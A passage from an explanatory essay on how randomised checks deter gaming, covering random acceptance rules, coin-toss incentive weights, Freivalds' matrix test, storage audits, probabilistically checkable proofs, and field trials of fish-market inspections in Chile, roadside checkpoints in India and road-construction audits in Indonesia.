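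In one of the paper's examples, half the applicants have a low value and are unqualified, and the other half have a high value and are qualified. An applicant loses 0.5 by faking the high value and gains 1 by being accepted. If the checker accepts only high values, every unqualified applicant fakes one and gets in. Accepting everybody or nobody is no better, so every fixed rule is right about half the applicants. If the checker instead accepts all high values and a random half of the low ones, faking raises an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance by 0.5. That gain only equals the loss from faking, so nobody fakes. The checker is then right about all the qualified applicants and half the unqualified ones, or 75% overall.

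This is consistent with the result about averages. The lottery is equivalent to a coin toss between two fixed rules, "accept everyone" and "accept only high values". The average of those rules half-accepts people with low values, which no single yes-or-no rule can do. A lender that could offer those applicants half a loan wouldn't need to randomize.

Braverman and Garg prove a more general version for a measure they call efficiency, which is accuracy minus whatever qualified people spend on raising their own features. If the costs of faking meet some simple conditions, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change their features. In another of their examples, scores run from 1 to 100, everyone with 50 or more is qualified, and each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. A cutoff of 52 sorts people perfectly, since someone on 49 would have to spend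 the full value of acceptance to reach it. But qualified people on 50 and 51 have to buy points to be accepted, and with one person at each score they spend 1 unit in total, the value of one acceptance. The checker could instead accept people on 49 with probability one third, those on 50 with probability two thirds, and everyone above 50. Nobody would then gain by buying points, and the expected number of mistakes would be only two thirds.

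The rule discourages faking by making a better score worth less, but it would also discourage someone who could improve honestly with similar effort. Braverman and Garg assume that qualifications are fixed, so their result concerns reducing gaming, not inducing real compliance.

It also requires the checker to keep its promise to use a lottery. Once applicants have revealed their true features, the checker will be tempted to drop the lottery and accept exactly the qualified ones. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists for every randomised rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one. If applicants expect the checker to give in, they will go back to faking. The law may also forbid a lottery between applicants with identical features. Braverman and Garg suggest making the features noisier, for instance by restricting what the checker may see, because it is easier to withhold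 information from an institution than to make it ignore what it knows.

The coin toss between two rooms doesn't depend on such a promise. The city can't tell which room a given owner prefers, so it expects the same results from both and has no reason to bias the toss. Ederer and colleagues find that a city does at least as well if it instead picks the better-paid room after seeing the results. The more an owner concentrates on one room, the less likely the city is to choose it, because that would cost more. This gives the owner another reason to balance the two rooms, and the income risk is also lower.

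### When fixed weights are better

Risk-averse people want compensation for uncertain pay, and the checker has to provide it. In the worked example, the toss adds only about 0.004 to the checker's costs, because the owner has already insured against most of the risk. Errors in measuring the work can add more. If the errors in the two rooms are independent, paying 0.5 for each room lets them partly cancel. Paying 1 for one room makes the whole bonus depend on a single measurement, which doubles the compensation for measurement error.

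The city could push the owner further towards equal effort by paying 2 per unit of cleanliness in the winning room and charging 1 per unit in the losing one. The expected rate for each room is still 0.5, but the efforts are nearly even, at 0.22 and 0.20. The compensation for independent errors is now ten times as large as under the fixed contract. If the same error affected both rooms equally, for example because the inspector was in a bad mood, all three schemes would require the same compensation for it. Random weights are therefore more attractive when measurements are precise or when errors tend to affect both rooms alike.

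Ederer and colleagues prove that some fixed contract beats the coin in each of these cases:

- The checker knows which task the agent finds easier, and can simply pay more for the other.
- The agent finds both tasks equally easy, and the measurement errors are not perfectly correlated.
- The agent is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks under the random scheme.
- The checker's wish for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference between the tasks.

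To put numbers on the last case, suppose the city counts effort in the more neglected room δ times as heavily as effort in the other, and there is no measurement error. If δ is 2, the coin toss in the worked example is worth 0.077 to the city after paying the owner, against 0.063 for the best menu of fixed contracts. If the city cares less about balance and δ is 1.2, the same as the owner's cost ratio, it does better with a fixed contract that gets only the easier room cleaned, which is worth 0.103 against 0.099 for the coin toss.

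With more than two tasks, the checker also has to decide how many to reward. In an extension of the model, each agent dislikes one task out of many, and the checker pays for a random subset. One example has ten tasks, a cost ratio of 1.2 for the disliked task, risk aversion of 1 and pay rates that add up to 20. If the checker puts all 20 on a single task, the agent puts 95% as much effort into the disliked task as into each of the others. This falls to 89% with two tasks at 10 each, and to 56% with five at 4 each. But when measurement errors are independent, the compensation for them is five times as high with one rewarded task as with five. Rewarding fewer tasks at higher rates therefore suits a checker who places a high value on balanced effort and can measure it accurately.

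Ederer and colleagues compare the coin throughout with contracts that pay a set rate for each measure. They acknowledge that a sufficiently elaborate fixed contract could always give the agent the same incentives as the coin at a lower cost. They defend the coin as a rule people can understand, citing an experiment by the economists Abeler and Jäger in which subjects facing complicated pay rules chose effort levels further from the ones that would have paid them best. The case for random weights therefore rests partly on their simplicity, and it would be weaker for an agent that handles complicated rules easily.

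### Testing random weights on people

Margaret Meyer, who co-developed the model, has also studied random contracts experimentally with Edoardo Gallo of Cambridge. She was scheduled to present the work, *Gaming and Stochastic Contracts: Experimental Evidence*, at an economic theory workshop on 1 June 2021, according to Oxford Talks, Oxford University's events listing. The listing doesn't include results, but the model makes clear predictions for an experiment of this kind.

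The most informative prediction is that random weights should reduce gaming most among the most risk-averse subjects, because in the model the whole benefit comes through risk aversion. Random weights might reduce gaming for other reasons, such as subjects splitting their effort evenly out of confusion or a sense of fairness, but these give no obvious reason for risk-averse subjects to respond more.

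Total effort should also fall. In the worked example, when the city replaces the fixed contract with a coin toss that has the same expected pay, the owner does more of the harder work, but total effort across the two rooms falls from 0.50 to 0.43. Whether the city is better off depends on how much it minds neglect of the second room, which a laboratory experiment can't determine.

People might also cut back for a reason that the model leaves out. In *Risk aversion and effort in an incentive pay scheme with multiplicative noise*, Zubanov tested 85 students on a task that required real work, where luck multiplied the rewards for effort. The more risk-averse students put in less effort. In another experiment, Zubanov found that attitudes to risk made little difference when luck added or subtracted an amount unrelated to effort. Random weights also multiply the rewards for work, because the more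 work the owner puts into a room, the more is wasted if that room loses the toss.

In the model, the owner can avoid most of this risk by balancing the two rooms, which is why r does not appear in the equation for total effort. People who don't spot this hedge, or don't bother with it, can reduce the risk by working less. If subjects hedge as the model predicts, those who work on both tasks should put in the same total effort, weighted by cost, however much they dislike risk. If they don't hedge, the most risk-averse should work least. Zubanov also found that a performance target weakened the link between risk aversion and low effort, so a checker who uses random weights might recover some of the lost work by also setting a target.

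## Random checks in computer science that are hard to fake

Random weights can change how people divide honest effort, but they don't help against a fake that scores well on every measure. For some kinds of work, computer scientists have designed random checks that such a fake can't pass.

### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the standard method takes about n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. Suppose a customer pays a computing firm to multiply two matrices, A and B, and the firm returns a matrix C. The customer wants to check that C is right without repeating the work.

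Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to do this in 1977. The customer makes a column r of n random numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. They multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times r. Multiplying a table by a column takes n² multiplications, so the test takes about three million instead of a billion. If C is right, the two answers always agree.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The correct product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the firm returns (4, 4) and (10, 9). There are four possible random columns.

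| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Fail |

The wrong table passes half the time, and no wrong table of any size passes more often. If an entry in C is wrong, changing the random number that multiplies it from 0 to 1, with the others held fixed, changes the gap between the two answers by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero both times. At least one column in every pair that differs only in that number therefore reveals the error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which applies the test to products supplied by a language model, notes that earlier rounds don't weaken it as long as the tables stay fixed and each column is fresh. Ten independent draws therefore miss a wrong product at most once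 in 1,024 times.

The customer is less likely to miss an error if the random numbers come from a wider range. If all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number p, and each entry of r is drawn at random from the p possible remainders, a single draw misses an error with probability at most 1/p. *Maverick* (2026) uses this version to check computations that a language model's operator has handed to someone else. With a prime near two billion, one draw is enough for most purposes.

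The check fails if the firm knows r in advance. If r will be the column (1, 1), only the row totals of C matter. The firm can find those totals, 8 and 18, by the customer's own quick method and return a table with rows (8, 0) and (18, 0), which passes even though every entry is wrong. A fresh random draw of r would expose this table half the time. For tables of 1,000 rows and columns, the forgery takes about two million multiplications instead of a billion.

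No forged table passes the check for every r. When r has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, it picks out one column of C, so a table that passes every possible check must be right in every entry.

The test is useful only when checking takes less work than doing the computation. *Maverick* points out that if the job is to multiply a table by a single column, Freivalds' method takes about as much work as the job itself. The test also doesn't show how the firm got its answer. A firm that found the correct product in an old file would pass, which would be fine for a customer who only wanted the product. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes sampled proofs for language model output, similarly notes that even checking every part of a computation would not prove how much physical computing took place.

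### Auditing a stored file

A customer who pays a company to store a large archive has a similar problem. The company might hide an accidental loss to protect its reputation, or delete files that nobody opens and resell the space. The customer could check by downloading everything, but would have to do so repeatedly.

Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, proposed a way for a customer to check that a storage company still has a file by testing random samples of it. Before uploading the file, the customer uses a secret key to compute a tag for each block of data, and stores the tags with the file. In an audit, the customer names some random blocks, and the company combines those blocks and their tags into one short answer. The customer can check the answer without having a copy of the file. No known method could produce a valid answer without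 the blocks in a realistic time.

The longer journal version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives the example of a file of 10,000 blocks, 1% of which the company has lost or altered. A single random request has a 99% chance of missing the damage, but the chance that 460 requests all miss it is about 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or just under 1%. The size of the file hardly matters, so 460 requests would also have about a 99% chance of finding the damage in a file of ten billion blocks with 1% missing.

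Sampling is much worse at finding small losses. If one block in 10,000 is missing, 460 requests have only a 4.6% chance of finding it, and the customer would need to request 9,900 blocks for a 99% chance. Small losses matter because a single wrong bit can make an encrypted file useless. The remedy is to change the file so that small losses do no harm.

An *error-correcting code* does this by adding redundant data, so that a computer can rebuild the original when some of the data is missing. Suppose the file contains only the numbers 3 and 5. The code treats them as the heights of a straight line at positions 1 and 2, and stores the line's heights at positions 1 to 6, which are 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. Any two of these determine the line, and therefore the file. To destroy the file, the company would have to delete at least five of the six numbers, and a request for one number at random would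 then expose the deletion at least five times out of six.

Practical codes use curves instead of lines and need much less extra space. *PORs*, published by Juels and Kaliski in the same year, gives the example of a two-gigabyte file. The customer divides the file into groups of 223 blocks and extends each group to 255, which allows the repair of up to 16 altered blocks per group. After the customer also hides a million random check blocks in it, the file is about 15% larger than the original. If the company altered 0.5% of the blocks at random, more than 750,000 in all, it would alter about 1.3 per group on average, and the chance of damage that the customer couldn't repair would be less than 1 in 200,000.

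If the customer requests 1,000 of the hidden check blocks in each audit, an audit has at least a 71% chance of detecting tampering on this scale, and the chance that twelve audits all miss it is less than one in a million. The code therefore lets the customer recover from small deletions, while the audits catch large ones. Ateniese and colleagues simulated a similar scheme in which each group of 128 blocks became 140 and the auditor requested 1,137 blocks. However many blocks the company deleted, its chance of destroying data without being caught stayed below 1 in 100,000.

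These figures are for a company that doesn't know which blocks belong together. If it did, it could ruin one group by altering 17 of the more than 150 million blocks, without touching any that the audits would request. Juels and Kaliski therefore encrypt the blocks and shuffle them into a secret order. But Ateniese and colleagues warn that a customer who later reads the file from beginning to end reveals that order to the company.

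### Proofs that can't hide a single error

Each of these methods checks one kind of job, but the *PCP theorem* applies to any mathematical proof or computation. PCP stands for *probabilistically checkable proof*, a proof written in a format that lets a checker judge it from a few random samples.

Random checks work poorly on an ordinary proof because it can go wrong in a single place. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, an overview by the computer scientist Madhu Sudan, gives the example of trick proofs that 1 = 2, in which every step but one is valid. A reader who samples ten lines from a thousand-line proof with one bad line has a 1% chance of finding it. Under the PCP theorem, anyone with a valid proof can rewrite it in a format that makes random checks effective. If the claim is false, any text offered as its proof will fail a substantial share of the possible checks. In one version,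 the checker reads three bits and finds an error in the proof of a false claim almost half the time, however long the proof is. Ten such checks, which read thirty bits in total, would miss a false claim about once in a thousand times.

Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* (2022) compares the problem to checking the bill for a dinner of a million people. Suppose the bill lists a million prices in groups of ten, with a subtotal for each group, another for each ten subtotals, and so on up to the total, for 111,111 small sums in all. A dishonest restaurant can inflate the total by getting just one sum wrong, so a guest who checks one at random has a 1 in 111,111 chance of finding the error.

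Moshkovitz, in *The Tale of the PCP Theorem*, outlines a way to spread the error. The restaurant treats the prices as points on a *polynomial*, a formula built from powers of variables, and uses it to extend the tables of prices and subtotals to many new positions. Just as two different straight lines cross at most once, two different polynomials of this simple kind agree at only a small share of positions. If the total is false, an equation must fail at some level of the sums between the prices and the total. The two sides of that equation are then different polynomials, so they disagree almost everywhere and a random position will probably reveal the error. The guest must also test along a random line whether the tables follow such formulas. For a bill of this size, Moshkovitz's formula gives 79 reads instead of a million, and repeating the method reduces the number further.

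The guarantee applies only to false claims. A proof of a true theorem might pass despite a misprint, which does no harm if the goal is just to find out whether the theorem is true.

Writing the proof takes more work than checking it. According to Quanta Magazine, a PCP for a practical computation in the 1990s would have taken thousands of years to produce and filled a hard drive the size of a planet. Later versions are far smaller, partly because the checker and the prover exchange several rounds of messages. Some cryptocurrency systems now use them so that a small computer can check large batches of transactions.

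### What makes these guarantees possible

In all three cases, either passing every possible check amounts to compliance, or passing without compliance is computationally infeasible. This rules out an all-purpose fake like the restaurant owner's, which the cost condition alone did not. A cheater can still hope for a lucky draw, but good checks make that unprofitable even without fines. Suppose a firm earns £100 for an accepted matrix product and spends £60 on computing it honestly. Returning nonsense costs nothing, but if it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten draws, it earns about 10p on average, compared with £40 for honest work. The customer needs to limit the number of attempts, because a firm that could resubmit nonsense for free would get it accepted after about a thousand tries on average.

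These guarantees need an exact definition of correctness, a commitment made before the draw, and draws that the other side can't predict.

An audit's definition of failure has to cover everything the customer cares about. A file can be intact but take hours to retrieve because the company has moved it to slow storage. Juels and Kaliski suggest treating a block as missing if it doesn't arrive within the time promised in the contract. This works because the contract sets a specific time limit, whereas a promise of "good service" would have to be defined exactly before an audit could enforce it.

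Commitment prevents the other side from fitting its answers to the questions. A firm that could choose C after seeing r would be as well off as one that had known r all along. In a PCP, the prover must fix its answer to every possible question beforehand, for example by writing down the whole proof, as Moshkovitz suggests. Sudan describes an alternative in which the checker questions two provers separately. Neither knows what the other was asked, so a false story is hard to keep consistent.

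Juels and Kaliski acknowledge that if a company can tell an audit from a genuine request for the file, it can pass every audit and still refuse to return the file. Their proof assumes that the company treats the two alike, and they argue that any useful definition needs some assumption of this kind.

Random checks can also become more predictable over time. Each hidden check block works only once, because requesting it reveals where it is. A million of them are enough for 1,000 audits, or one a day for nearly three years. If the customer edits a few blocks of the file, the company also learns that those are not check blocks and can delete them with less risk.

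### Good teaching and honest advice

A regulator that wants financial advisers to give honest advice can arrange commitment and unpredictability fairly easily. Advisers can submit their client files at the end of the year, and the regulator can then pick some at random. Deciding what counts as honest advice is the difficult part.

The regulator could define good advice as whatever a panel of experts would approve after reading the file and interviewing the client. The sampling calculation then applies. If the panel would reject 1% of 10,000 files, a random sample of 460 has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But this guarantee covers only the panel's verdict. An adviser who learns to write files that impress experts, and to choose clients who won't complain, could give poor advice and still pass, whichever files are sampled.

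Repeated checks are also less useful here. Ten rounds of Freivalds' test are powerful because each round has at least an even chance of exposing any error. Suppose that half of all dishonest files would fool every expert on the panel, and that each review has an even chance of exposing any one of the rest. One review misses 75% of dishonest files, and ten reviews still miss just over 50%. More reviews would hardly help, because almost all the remaining files are ones the panel can't detect.

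There is also no known equivalent of an error-correcting code for advice, which would rewrite the advice so that one omission caused errors throughout the file. If an adviser fails to mention a cheaper fund, that may be the only omission, and every figure in the file may be correct. If the adviser ruins one client, good advice to the other 9,999 doesn't repair the damage, and a sample of 460 files has only a 4.6% chance of including that client's.

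The regulator can borrow part of the idea by comparing records that ought to agree. It might check the adviser's notes against the client's recollection, the fund's sales records and the adviser's commission payments. A restaurant inspector could compare the temperature log with electricity bills and repair invoices. Lying then takes more effort because the lie has to be consistent in several places, but it doesn't necessarily take more effort than honesty, and it will take less for someone who is good at inventing consistent records.

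Teaching is easier to check where its aims are exact. A pupil who could give any of the 144 products in the twelve times tables without help knows the tables, so a random selection of questions is a sound test. There is no such list for curiosity and creative thinking, Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples of neglected aims. Hidden software tests for AI systems fall in between, because each test has an exact answer but the tests together may not define everything the user wants.

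A checker can sometimes replace a vague question with a closely related exact one. Sudan describes someone trying to convince a partner that an expensive wine is worth buying, when the partner says it tastes the same as a cheap one. The partner can pour glasses at random and ask which wine is in each. Someone who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row right. Ten correct answers are therefore strong evidence that the wines taste different, though the partner may still think the expensive one isn't worth the money.

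## Field experiments that varied inspections

Most regulators have to send people out to look, because they can't make one fault show up everywhere, as the designers of checkable proofs can. The people being inspected can watch the inspectors and adjust. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (*Slippery Fish*, 2022) studied this adjustment in a randomised trial with Sernapesca, Chile's fisheries service. They varied how often inspectors visited fish vendors and how predictable the visits were, and sent undercover shoppers to find out what the inspectors missed.

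### Illegal hake in Chilean street markets

Chile bans catching and selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. The ban is hard to enforce at sea because the boats go out at night from hundreds of coastal villages. Sernapesca therefore decided to inspect the vendors who sell the fish in outdoor markets.

These vendors travel in groups called circuits. A circuit might set up in one neighbourhood every Wednesday and Sunday, and in another every Tuesday and Friday. A vendor who knows that the inspector always comes on Wednesday can sell hake on Tuesday instead.

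The trial took place in September 2015 and covered 106 circuits in central Chile, outside Santiago. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of them to receive inspections. In 39, inspectors were to keep to a fixed schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at 9am. In the other 44, the researchers picked new days at random each week. They also varied the number of visits, planning one a week for 49 circuits and about two a week for 34. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. The inspectors followed their usual procedures and did not know they were part of a study.

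The mystery shoppers were mostly women between 40 and 50, like the markets' typical customers. They asked for hake even if they couldn't see any, and didn't know which markets were due for inspections. Over the month they made about 900 visits to stalls. Inspectors reported illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate the shoppers found, so the official records greatly overstated compliance.

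The share of stalls offering hake fell by 36 percentage points during September even in the circuits with no planned inspections. The table shows how much further it fell elsewhere and each approach's cost per fish saved. It also covers a publicity campaign aimed at customers, which the researchers tested alongside the inspections.

| Approach | Extra fall in stalls selling any hake (percentage points) | Standard error | Cost per hake saved |
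|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable inspections | 19.2 | 9.4 | $4.51 |
| Predictable inspections | 6.0 | 8.3 | $13.11 |
| Less frequent inspections | 16.2 | 9.0 | $4.13 |
| More frequent inspections | 7.0 | 9.5 | $17.79 |
| Publicity campaign alone | 13.1 | 7.4 | $4.98 |

The standard errors are large, so the figures are imprecise. But if predictability made no difference, a gap this large between the first two rows would appear by chance less than 4% of the time. The trial is therefore reasonably good evidence that unpredictable visits worked better than predictable ones, but it doesn't clearly show that predictable visits worked at all.

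The evidence on frequency is weaker. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that frequent visits backfired, but the 9-point gap they found would appear by chance 28% of the time. The gap also shrinks to under 6 points when they count stalls that closed during the month as selling no hake, while the gap for predictability stays at about 13. A safer conclusion is that the extra visits brought no visible benefit.

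Sernapesca also made fewer visits than planned. It reached 69% of the circuits assigned to inspections, and averaged about 1.4 visits over the month in the low-frequency group and 4.1 in the high-frequency group. The trial therefore compared rare visits with roughly weekly ones, and can't show the effect of daily visits.

The groups also differed before the inspections began, which is another reason for caution. Stalls in markets assigned inspections without publicity were about 9 percentage points more likely to sell hake than stalls in the comparison group. That may have been chance, and the researchers measured changes from each group's starting point, but hake sales had more room to fall in the group that started higher.

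### How a visit can teach evasion

To explain why more visits might not help, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak model a vendor who can sell hake openly, sell it in a way that inspectors may miss, or not sell it. A day's illegal sales are worth v. An inspector comes with probability θ, and the fine is Ω. Evasion costs the vendor c and, if an inspector comes, works with probability g. The three choices are worth, on average:

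- selling openly: v − θΩ
- selling with evasion: v − θΩ(1 − g) − c
- not selling: 0

Suppose v is 10 and the fine is 50. A vendor who knows no tricks will stop selling once the daily chance of a visit exceeds 10/50, or 0.2. Now suppose the vendor discovers a trick that costs 2 and works 60% of the time. Selling with the trick pays as long as the chance of a visit is below

(10 − 2)/(50 × 0.4) = 0.4.

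Sernapesca would have to visit twice as often to get the same compliance. At a visit probability of 0.3, the vendor would stop selling at first and start again after learning the trick. At a probability below about 0.07, the vendor wouldn't bother with the trick and would sell openly.

If sellers had a trick that worked more than 84% of the time, even daily visits would not deter them, because the expected fine would be below 8 and selling would still be profitable. This is another case of the cost condition. Sernapesca could respond with a larger fine or by learning to spot the trick. Doubling the fine to 100 would reduce the required visit probability in the original example from 0.4 to 0.2.

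In the model, the vendor doesn't know θ and estimates it from past visits. Each visit deters the vendor by raising this estimate, but the vendor also learns how inspectors work. A vendor may notice, for instance, that they rarely open the coolers at the back of the stall. The first few visits mainly deter, because the vendor doesn't yet know enough to evade inspectors, but in later visits the effect of this learning may outweigh the deterrence.

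Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak simulate how vendors learn to evade inspections, using a learning curve under which evasion works about 8% of the time after five visits, 35% after six and 62% after seven, but never more than 70%. A vendor with a 50% chance of a visit each day reaches the sixth visit after 12 days on average, while one with a 30% chance takes 20 days. The more frequent visits prevent more sales at first and fewer between about day 12 and day 24. After that they prevent more again, because vendors in both groups have learned to evade. Less frequent visits only delay the learning, which may be enough for a ban that lasts a month but would not be for restaurant hygiene. The timing depends on the learning curve, which the researchers chose as an illustration and didn't estimate from the markets.

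In a 2019 version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak credit the idea to the economist Deniz Okat, who argued in *Deterring Fraud by Looking Away* (2016) that people who repeatedly face the same audit method learn to exploit its weaknesses. If so, changing the method might be as effective as using it less often. Vendors would learn less from each visit if inspectors sometimes searched the coolers, sometimes asked for receipts and sometimes posed as customers. But the Chilean trial randomised only the timing and frequency of visits, not what inspectors looked for.

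The model also implies that predictable visits can make sense when inspectors are scarce. Suppose vendors work in two markets and know the trick from the example, so each market needs a visit probability above 0.4. If Sernapesca has enough inspectors for a total probability of 1, it can visit each market half the time and stop sales in both. If the total is only 0.6, an even split gives each market 0.3 and stops nobody in the long run. Sernapesca would do better to make all its visits to one market, much as Lazear's teacher sometimes does better by naming the exam topics.

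### Hidden fish and "frozen" fish

The mystery shoppers noticed vendors evading inspections in two ways. Some kept their hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. They lost sales this way, because displaying fish is their main form of advertising. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed that it had been frozen since August, before the ban began. The ban covers frozen hake too, but inspectors were much less likely to issue a fine for it. Many vendors told the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was really fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake than stalls with one.

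After inspections began, 7.2% of vendors in circuits assigned to inspections sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. The shoppers found neither in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one. In uninspected markets closer than that, about 4% of vendors used one of these tricks, which suggests that information spread between markets.

Evasion became more common during the month. By the end, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas hid it or called it frozen, and after a fourth visit virtually all of them did. Some vendors seem to have changed tactics, because the share of all stalls selling hidden or "frozen" hake also rose. The rise among stalls still selling hake isn't enough to show this, since it would also happen if the vendors who sold openly were the first to stop.

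A researcher who counted only the fish on display would have mistaken some of the hiding for compliance. In markets with inspections but no publicity, sales of fresh hake on open display fell by 17.8 points more than in the comparison group. Sales of any hake fell by only 13.0 points more, and that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Vendors also seem to have moved their sales to other days and places. Among circuits that had received the same number of visits, those with visits spread across more markets sold less hake in the second half of the month. Each additional market was associated with a reduction of about 9 points. Sernapesca chose which markets to visit within each circuit, partly for convenience, so this comparison isn't randomised and the difference may have other causes.

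The researchers found no sign that illegal fish sales moved to circuits without inspections. Hake sales were slightly lower in uninspected markets that were near inspected ones or shared their suppliers than in other uninspected markets, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The inspections may also have affected fishermen. Those in villages with an inspected circuit nearby were 24 percentage points more likely than others to say they had earned less that September than the year before.

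### Persuading the customers

For the publicity campaign, Sernapesca sent letters to 20,400 addresses, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people to respect the hake ban. Where the campaign ran without inspections, sales of fresh hake on display fell by 13.3 points more than in the comparison group, and sales of any hake by 13.1. The two figures are almost the same because the shoppers found no hidden or "frozen" hake in these markets. Hiding hake protects vendors from inspectors but doesn't help them sell it to customers who don't want it.

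In the model, the campaign lowers v, the value of selling. If v falls from 10 to 6 in the worked example, a vendor who knows the trick will stop selling once the chance of a visit exceeds (6 − 2)/(50 × 0.4), or 0.2. The campaign would then offset the vendor's entire gain from learning to evade. In the trial, however, publicity and inspections together reduced sales of any hake by 13.9 points, hardly more than either did alone.

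The campaign's estimated effect depends partly on which markets count as treated. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak count every market in the municipalities where the campaign covered two-thirds of neighbourhoods, because people shop outside their own neighbourhood. Of the customers surveyed in untreated neighbourhoods of these municipalities, 69% lived in treated neighbourhoods. When they count only markets in treated neighbourhoods, the estimated effect falls to about 7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

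The cost figures are equally uncertain, but the campaign appears to have cost less per fish than inspections overall ($6.05) and slightly more than unpredictable or infrequent inspections. The Chilean government chose to expand the campaign in 2016 and to run similar ones for bans on three other species. It expected vendors to keep finding new ways around inspections, whereas it could reuse the campaign.

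### Moving the checkpoints in India

Drink-drivers can avoid a predictable check by taking another road. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, by Banerjee, Duflo, Keniston and Singh, reports a trial in which police in the Indian state of Rajasthan set up roadside breath tests. Some police stations kept their checkpoint at the most promising location, while others rotated it among three locations. The researchers also varied how often the checkpoints operated. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. The researchers also found evidence that drivers learned the pattern of enforcement and responded to it.

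These results are especially useful because they measure the harm the police wanted to prevent. A drunk driver who took a back road to avoid the breath test could still cause an accident, and that accident would count against the policy. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of unpredictability, because rotation made the checkpoints harder to avoid but also put police on more roads.

### Certain audits of Indonesian roads

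Inspecting everyone would end evasion only if evaders relied solely on not being inspected. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested something close to universal inspection in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with government money. A typical grant was $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly selected 283 of the villages, by subdistrict, where officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely examine their project. The auditors would check the accounts, inspect the road and read out their findings at a public meeting.

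Officials could steal by billing for rock nobody had delivered or for work villagers had done unpaid. To estimate how much was missing, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and measure the layers of sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team also built four short roads to find out how much material is lost in honest construction. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent.

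On average, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. Olken's estimates of the reduction range from about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the method and on whether they include extras such as drains and retaining walls. Some are too uncertain to rule out chance. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction had no less spending missing than those still waiting for their audit, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

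Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when villages were certain to be audited, partly because an audit rarely led to a serious penalty. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were usually breaches of procedure, such as a missing receipt or an unrecorded supplier's bid. Such breaches might look suspicious without proving theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing spending in those villages to about 6%.

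The auditors did not examine who got the paid jobs, and Olken's household survey suggests that officials took advantage of this. About 30% of households had a member who worked for pay on the road. Guaranteed audits raised the chance of such work by about 8 percentage points more for relatives of village officials, and 14 points more for relatives of the project's head, than for other households. *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary of the trial by the research network J-PAL, describes this as a shift to nepotism, which was harder for an audit to detect.

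Olken is more cautious, because officials who were nervous about the audit may have hired relatives they trusted to do good work. If so, they might also have hired more villagers with many social ties, who had a reputation to protect, but Olken found no clear increase. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken considers this evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

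If the extra hiring was a substitute for theft, more frequent audits wouldn't stop this displacement, because every project in the audited group was already certain to be audited and the audits didn't cover hiring. The government would have to add a check on who was working and how they got the job. The trial can't show whether surprise audits would have helped, because it compared rare audits with certain ones that officials knew about in advance. Olken suggests that an audit chance of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit at a lower cost, but he didn't test this.

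Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking themselves. In some villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 points, but missing materials did not fall, and materials made up most of the budget. Olken's explanation is that workers had a personal reason to check that they received their wages, whereas nobody had much to gain personally by counting truckloads of rock. Villagers probably did not lack information, because their suspicions of corruption matched overcharging for materials better than they matched missing wages.

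### After the trial ends

When researchers assign inspections at random, they can show that an inspection schedule changed people's behaviour. This is hard to establish by comparing places that inspectors chose for their own reasons. But a trial usually ends before people have finished adapting. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite an Indian scheme to penalise absent nurses. It worked at first, so researchers would have judged it a success after a one-month trial, but it had no effect after 18 months because health officials had undermined it.

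Olken warns that repeated audits might give village officials time to build relationships with the auditors and bribe them. He suggests rotating the auditors, or making audits rarer and penalties higher. Rare visits could also fail over a longer period in the way Lukyanov describes, because Chilean fish vendors who saw no inspector for months might decide that Sernapesca had stopped inspecting. In the experiment, they had only a few weeks to reach that conclusion.

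A trial can also miss harm that nobody measures. The mystery shoppers could ask whether a stall had hake but not how much, because an ordinary customer wouldn't ask that. A vendor who cut sales from fifty fish to five would look the same as one who cut nothing. The shoppers also couldn't safely look for bribes or threats, and vendors who sold hake only to regular customers would have appeared to comply. Olken estimates a net benefit of $245 per audited village, but that figure doesn't include any harm from giving jobs to officials' relatives.

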